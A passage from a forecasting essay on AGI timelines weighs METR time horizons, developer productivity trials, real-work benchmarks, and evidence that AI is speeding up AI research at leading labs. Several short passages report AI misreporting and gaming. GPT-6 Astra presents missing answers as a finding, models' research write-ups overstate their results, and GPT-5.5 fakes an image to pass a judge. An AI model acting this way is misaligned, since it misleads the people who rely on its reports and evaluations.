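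METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They have clear instructions and a definite end, nothing changes while the agent is thinking, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues gave each task that takes people longer than a minute a "messiness" score based on 16 factors, such as whether it involves an unfamiliar situation or requires real-time coordination. Each extra point reduced success by about 8% relative to what a task's length would predict. Witkin notes that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

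Kwa and colleagues reply that the messier tasks had a similar trend. From the start of 2023, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and the messier half. If messiness only lowers the starting point, it delays the milestone by a fixed number of doublings, which would take a year or two. METR's follow-up study found exponential growth in other subjects too, though METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

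This is evidence that progress is not confined to tidy programming puzzles, but it has two weaknesses. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The comparison also ends before most of the expansion in reinforcement learning, which rewards work that a program can check, so AI could have improved at similar rates on clean and messy tasks until 2024 and faster on clean ones since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to verify.

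METR's newer tests suggest that the gap is still large. Other follow-up work by METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program applied its usual checks. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its own staff's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results, from the same months in which AI was proving famous conjectures, show how far behind models are in this kind of judgment. To find out how fast models are catching up, METR would have to repeat the tests over several generations of them.

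### A month-long task and a month on the job

80,000 Hours suggests that a model able to do month-long tasks on METR's scale may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. METR is more careful, comparing its tasks to work for a new hire or freelance contractor who has to learn everything from the instructions. A long-serving employee does much more in a month because they already know the software, the customers and what went wrong last time.

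METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as its engineers, which gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge speeds up work, although the comparison covers only five software problems. To match a month of an experienced engineer's work, a model would need a horizon of five to 18 contractor-months. If the horizon doubles every four months, this moves the date from August 2028 to between mid-2029 and early 2030. If it doubles every seven months, the date would be 2031 or 2032. The estimate assumes that a model starts each task without this knowledge, as a contractor does, so a model that could remember months of work at the same company would need a shorter horizon.

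A month at work is also rarely one long task. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at once. Its long tasks are more like tracking down faults in a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. Someone whose month consists of 100 unrelated small jobs could be easier to replace than the horizon suggests, provided the model gets them right. METR has no task comparable to spending a month persuading three departments to agree on a plan.

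Companies' own records offer a more direct comparison. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, it compares a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, a 133-fold gap. However, the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of test results. 80,000 Hours gives an 80% horizon of three hours for the same month, which would reduce the gap to 15-fold. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. METR checked that people could complete all its original tasks, but if more than a fifth of the requests inside a company were impossible, no model could reach 80% there.

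If the gap stays at 15-fold, which is 3.9 doublings, and task length keeps doubling every four months, AI would handle month-long tasks inside OpenAI around the end of 2029. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Four months at one company is too short to establish a rate, and staff may have given the models harder tasks over that time. If the slower growth continues, though, the gap will widen, and AI could complete month-long benchmark tasks in 2028 but still be many years from doing a month of an engineer's job.

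## AI at real work, and the argument that something essential is missing

Letting people do their own work with and without AI is a more direct test of how much it helps. METR tried this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, although the developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%.

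People still cite this result, but the developers were using the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR has since measured the benefit in several other ways:

| Measurement | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | February to June 2025 | 19% more time with AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | from August 2025 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
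| Second trial, 47 new developers | from August 2025 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey of 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | median claim of 1.4 to 2 times as much value and 3 times the speed |
| One fixed task, newer model against older | published November 2026 | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

The second trial probably understates the benefit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, at least not for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose five tasks take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on four of them and 90% on the fifth.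 If developers withhold the fifth, the trial finds a saving of 5% when the true figure is 22%.

The tasks developers did submit give some reason to doubt that AI would have saved enormous amounts of time on the ones they withheld. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of only 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The estimate for the developer who gained the most was 25%.

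The survey probably overstates the gains from AI. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that it slowed developers down. Seven claimed gains of at least tenfold. METR (2026) could check the public work of two of them and judged both claims exaggerated. Claims about speed are even less useful than claims about value, because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard three times as fast with AI, but would never have bothered to build one without it. This evidence suggests to me a gain of somewhere between 1.2 and 2 times for software work in early 2026, though no single measurement establishes it.

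Everyone in METR's newest experiment worked on the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks from the study. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is very easy to check.

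When AI speeds up individual tasks, a company's output doesn't necessarily rise as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted coding AI at different times. The AI made coding more productive, but output rose by less because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) similarly reports that developers are writing much more code, but software releases haven't increased as much. AI companies may gain more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

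### Giving AI the whole project

Researchers can also give AI a whole piece of work and compare the result with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, does this with tasks from 44 occupations. Specialists judge the results without knowing which ones a person produced. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons in December 2025. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which uses real freelance projects, the same model matched the professional only 2.5% of the time.

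Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval supplies detailed instructions and the necessary files, and usually asks for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The RLI includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, where a worker has to operate specialised programs and see or hear whether the result is any good. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for picking occupations by their share of the economy, arguing that the best models will never be worth their price for much of that work. The paper's own test covers fields such as chip design and biology instead. That makes sense for predicting who will pay for AI, but a forecaster using the LEAP definition of AGI also needs results for the occupations it leaves out.

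The RLI has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, from Fable 5, up from 2.5% less than eight months earlier. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and 24 hours on each project, so it was often much cheaper than the freelancer. An S-shaped curve through those two scores would reach 50% in early 2027 and 90% before the end of that year, but two scores are very little evidence for a forecast. Part of the rise also came from better tools and from a second AI that criticised the first AI's drafts.

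Longer projects on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, tasks a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons work well for software, where longer tasks are usually harder, but they can't be used to predict when AI will automate all remote work.

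In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic and planning an experiment. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much information as a new employee would have, and a single attempt. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another, and the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

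Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch tested six models on such tasks again in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks, so even the highest score there doesn't mean that a model can do this work unaided. Epoch's test could also miss progress. Before publishing the October results, the staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could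 usually do it, and they now use AI for that step. If they keep removing tasks that AI can do, the test will only include tasks that it fails.

### Reliability over a whole day

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which each agent worked nine-hour days at 56 simulated companies, with 15 simulated colleagues, a handbook of 29 documents, and new requests arriving during the day. Because one serious mistake can spoil a day of otherwise good work in many jobs, an agent passed a day only if it did everything required and nothing forbidden. Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of its days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

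Small differences in reliability can produce gaps as wide as these. In a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing without an error from 12% to 82%. If each simulated day had 20 independent duties, Fable 5.2 would have completed each one 98.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for a model that passed 20% of days. Fable 5.2 would still pass all five days of a working week only 16% of the time.

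An agent can also become more reliable by learning to correct its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right at first, then notices and fixes nine out of ten errors. It ends up with 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%, of steps right, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none.

### Predictions that have failed

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models could never be reliable because their errors accumulate. If every token has a chance *e* of taking an answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But in 2024, o1 wrote answers of roughly that length and solved most AIME problems. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and recovering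 is one of the main things that reasoning models learned to do.

LeCun has a stronger case when he argues that text teaches a system too little about the physical world. In 2022 he doubted that even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, though chatbots could soon explain this. But the poor 3D models that AI systems produced on the RLI suggest that they still handle space poorly, even though companies now train them on images as well.

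The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and would have to be combined with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. He also predicted that AI in 2029 would still be unable to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Marcus can fairly point out that the checking program, Lean, is symbolic, and that agents now routinely write and run ordinary code. He was right that something useful was missing, but companies could add it as a tool without replacing the language model. His prediction that no AI will be a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks more likely to hold, though most definitions of AGI don't require that skill.

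François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he argued that language models mostly reapply memorised patterns. After o3 did well on his first set of puzzles, ARC Prize made harder ones. The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

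MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI's setup preserved Astra's reasoning between moves, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison had less favourable conditions. Part of the improvement over those models therefore comes from the setup. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. Still, these systems learn new games about as efficiently as people do, which makes it hard to argue that they can't learn anything unfamiliar.

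Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, changed his mind about coding agents within a few months. In October 2025 he called the excitement about them exaggerated and expected their weaknesses, including their inability to keep learning, to take about a decade to fix. In late January 2026 he wrote that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. In November he wrote about 80% of his code himself, with autocomplete, and in December he left about 80% to agents. He added that they still made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them. This is one expert's experience, but agents became very useful to him before anyone had solved continual learning.

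### Objections that still stand

Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) argues for later dates mainly because models lack continual learning. An employee usually improves after being corrected, but a model's parameters stay the same after training, so a correction helps only if it is in the text the model reads. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each pupil after one mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

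His diagnosis still looks right. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports similar evidence from software. Agents worked on private code from real companies, each with its own rules and habits, and the best agent succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, though the test has only ten tasks. But Latent Space's testers, who tried GPT-6 Astra on their own practical work, were convinced that it was a "fully capable" AI engineer. Both results make sense if models do well when the instructions contain most of what they need, and much worse when the important knowledge is spread through a company.

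The best reply is that a model can keep its experience as text. Several models in 2026 can take in about a million tokens at once. A working month of thought, at 10,000 tokens an hour, comes to about 1.7 million tokens, which wouldn't fit, but a good summary would. Notes are better suited to facts, such as which customer wants invoices in euros, than to an editor's sense of when a shot has gone on too long. Companies could instead train each new model on records of the previous one's work, which would benefit every copy. Epoch's test allows only one attempt, so it measures something like an employee's first day. To find out how much these methods help, researchers would have to give the same agents feedback over several months.

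Models also need far more data than people do. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child encounters by the early teens. Sceptics expected this to limit AI wherever data is scarce. In mathematics and programming, companies got around the problem by having models generate their own examples, which were then checked, and results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest models can learn simple rules quickly. Models still trail people in longer games. On the hardest setting of Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released in 2026, GPT-6 Astra wins 35% of the time. Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win about 95%, though those players have practised a great deal.

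In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski argues that this inefficiency isn't fundamental. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child gets. With some changes to their design and repeated passes over the same text, the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, which Demski compares to a middle-school pupil's writing. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. But neither fact shows that a model could learn an unusual job from a week of watching someone do it.

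Models also still struggle with vague goals. One RLI client asked for a 60-second animated advertisement to build trust in a tree-care company, and supplied only a recorded voice-over. Newer models' attempts looked better than those of older models, but not good enough to accept. In Epoch's October test, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of the organisation's graphic style. Models in the same test could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing experiments to pursue them.

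OpenAI says that Astra understands users' intentions much better than earlier models and that users can trust its judgement, but OpenAI is selling Astra. The sixfold rise on the RLI is better evidence of progress, because people judged the work. It may be hard to replace those people with AI graders, which matters to anyone who hopes to use such graders to train models on this kind of task. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and calibrated it to match human judgements of older models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would help a company choose between them, but a model trained on its verdicts might learn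 to fake more pictures.

### How many ideas are missing

About three quarters of the researchers in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Benson-Tilsen supports that view by arguing that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few of them. In his view, children work out what a chair is largely by themselves and learn the word later, whereas models pick up concepts that people have already written down. He therefore expects models to do poorly on anything truly new.

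In 2025 Demski agreed that this described the models he used. They could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook does, but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly different. Their proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden error. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 have made those examples outdated, but they don't settle Benson-Tilsen's larger point, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether its idea is original or a clever combination of published ones. Patel suggests that a more revealing test would be to train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how soon it discovers general relativity.

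Demski expects companies to keep finding new methods. He counts two major changes in about four years: training chatbots on human feedback, in 2022, and training reasoning models on checkable problems, in 2024. If changes of that size arrive at random at the same average rate, there is about a 79% chance of at least one more before 2030, but only a 20% chance of three or more. A forecaster who thinks AI lacks one important idea can therefore expect AGI much sooner than one who thinks it lacks three. Benson-Tilsen would probably reject even the 79% figure. He doesn't think current systems have the ability he describes, so neither change would count towards the rate.

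Demski also argues that a failed attempt doesn't stop developers, because they can try again as often as they like. They also don't have to find every missing idea themselves if AI becomes good enough at AI research to find the rest. Patel now takes a similar view. He still considers AI worse than people at almost everything, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 because programs can measure the results of much AI research. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". If such an uneven system is good at AI research, its failures at video editing and graphic design may delay AGI very little.

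## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Developing a better model requires people to write code, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. If this makes research faster, each model helps to build the next one sooner, and a forecast that simply extends past trends will give dates that are too late. Outsiders had little evidence about this until the second half of 2026, when several companies published figures about their own research and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

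### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of staff numbers, AI use and the computing used for training. It also saw test scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to run those models itself.

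The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, with unpublished evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

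*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them would make the earlier pace look too fast.

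Unreleased models matter a great deal here because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered that possibility in the spring, when Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where the steeper trend began. If Mythos was just a larger model that used more computing than the trend predicted, later models might return to the old pace. They did not, and METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause.

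That still doesn't show that AI was the cause. Epoch AI found that growth in its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, when AI could do very little research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so a new method can nearly double the pace without any help from AI. METR's comparison period begins at about that time, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier speedup. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

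If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.3. Even that lower figure is at the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026. Both figures are far below the speedup that employees report in their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gives such answers very little weight. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and the way the company framed its questions.

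Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer that Anthropic made during talks with METR.

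In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version made this claim less confidently, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in it. In METR's view, the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), although Anthropic might have been expected to exaggerate because it was about to sell shares to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

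METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So far the acceleration comes mostly from people working faster with AI.

### What the companies report about themselves

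OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

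Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures running time, with agents working a total of 24.8 hours, often several at once, for each eight-hour human day. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious fault. Spending figures also fail to separate useful work from wasted work. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest.

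A follow-up in November covered some results as well as use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An agent that can watch a training run overnight lets a researcher sleep and may prevent some wasted computing, but it doesn't replace the engineer who writes the core code.

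Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a different kind of measure, the share of research that AI leads. The share was under 1% in February. By August it was 26%, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If Claude did that 26% without taking any human time and helped with nothing else, the staff could get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data and projects that Claude will lead most research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

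The code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is public, so outsiders can check some of the company's programming. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each person's day. The share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of work was 2% in spring 2025 and about 1% that autumn, then rose to 5% in early 2026 and 8% that spring. If the estimates are right, AI must be saving some of these engineers a great deal of time. But the three models' estimates often differed by a factor of 2.5. Epoch also treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or something simpler.

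By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Decrypt also reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

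Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, because help from AI could have kept the index on a straight line if progress would otherwise have slowed, as it might have once the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence about the size of the effect. That report is also a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling applies to the whole industry.

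### Giving AI the research problem

Experiments that leave the whole problem to AI have produced much less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. Epoch reports that, after thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their results are less informative about invention because they had already been exposed to the method.

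In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Fable 5 also let people in METR's fixed-task experiment match eight hours of earlier work in about 4.4 hours. It can therefore be very useful to someone who knows what to try, even if it is poor at inventing things on its own. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, and it explains how a company can speed up while models keep failing tests of autonomous research.

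However, the tests cover only one training method and two research questions, and spending on them was modest. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a company could do the same for an algorithm it badly wanted. It is uncertain whether more money would have helped, because both models in Epoch's test made poor use of the room they had to run experiments.

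### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The size of the overstatement depends on what researchers do with the code.

Suppose coding takes up half of an eight-day project and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project then takes four and a half days, so the researcher can finish about 1.8 times as many projects in the same time. Economists call this a fixed-proportions model because every project needs code and thought in the same ratio.

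Researchers can also change the ratio. With cheap code, they might test five versions of an idea where they would once have argued about which one to test. A Cobb–Douglas model allows this kind of substitution. It gives research output as

output = code^β · other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that coding used to take. With β at one half, eight times as much code and no change in other work give 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output.

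Kwa, of METR, made this calculation in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with. He points out that Anthropic measured how much code its researchers produced, not how fast they wrote it. In the fixed-proportions model, a researcher who codes eight times as fast produces only 1.8 times as much code, because there is no use for more. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the amount of code. So if the amount rose eightfold, either researchers have found some use for the extra code or much of it is nearly worthless. When Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work, his result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91.

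The larger doubts are about the code itself. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. People also write code of little value, such as code to diagram every task in a project, and AI probably speeds up that work the most.

Research also needs computing for experiments, so a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole process by the same factor. Kwa uses a rule Greenblatt suggested, in which the overall pace grows with researcher output to the power 0.55 and with computing to the power 0.45. The last column applies that rule with computing held constant.

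| Assumption | Researcher output | Overall research pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, coding 8 times as fast | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Unimportant code gains most, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Unimportant code gains most | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, all code equally useful | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Kwa's own central estimate is that researcher output is multiplied by about 2.5. By the same rule, doubling the overall pace would take about 3.5 times the researcher output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that it may take workers who are five times as fast. The figures in the last column resemble the 1.3 to 1.7 calculated above from METR's assessment, but the two are only roughly comparable because METR measured test scores, which also rise as companies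 use more computing for training. Still, neither method supports a speed-up close to eightfold or twelvefold.

### When gains would feed on themselves

A pace 1.7 times as fast brings dates closer, but forecasters can account for it by moving along the same trend more quickly. That adjustment would not capture a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research itself and improves algorithms so much that progress keeps accelerating even without more chips.

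Whether this can happen depends on a race between two effects. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so research effort grows. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that AI has taken over all the research and that each doubling in the efficiency of its algorithms doubles the research effort. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. The time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before, is then

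2^(1/r − 1).

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and progress is exponential. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow. If *r* is 1.5, each takes 79% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four months, ten would then take about a year and a half, compared with more than three years if *r* were 1. An algorithm can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* would presumably fall eventually. People who expect an explosion therefore also have to argue that it would last long enough to matter.

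The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. A million brilliant researchers with one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting for it. In Greenblatt's rule, research effort with a fixed stock of chips grows only with the power 0.55 of the labour, which changes the formula to

2^(1/r − 0.55).

Progress now accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With *r* at 1.5, which gives an explosion in the other model, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about five years.

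One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. The number of experiments then grows along with the AI workforce, and the condition is again that *r* is above 1. This works as long as small experiments help predict the results of large training runs. Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a large run from the first, which is encouraging, but some ideas work on small models and fail on big ones. If researchers have to test every important idea near full size, more efficient algorithms will help less, because companies also use the computing they save to train larger models.

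Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully and stopping hopeless ones early. Programming time, as well as chips, has limited research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. This is a gain, but the extra experiments can then end up waiting for computing capacity instead of programmers.

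Nobody knows *r* for AI research well enough to settle this, because computing, data and the number of researchers have all grown at once. METR's evidence doesn't settle it either, because people still direct the work at Anthropic, so the doubled pace mostly reflects faster assistance. METR (2026) also warns that faster growth in capability shows up only after a company has built the model. A feedback loop could therefore begin some time before it affects test scores.

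### From mathematics to AI research

Patel's essay of November 2026 argues that the loop of AI improving AI is close. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, because it went so quickly from failing school competitions to solving famous open problems.

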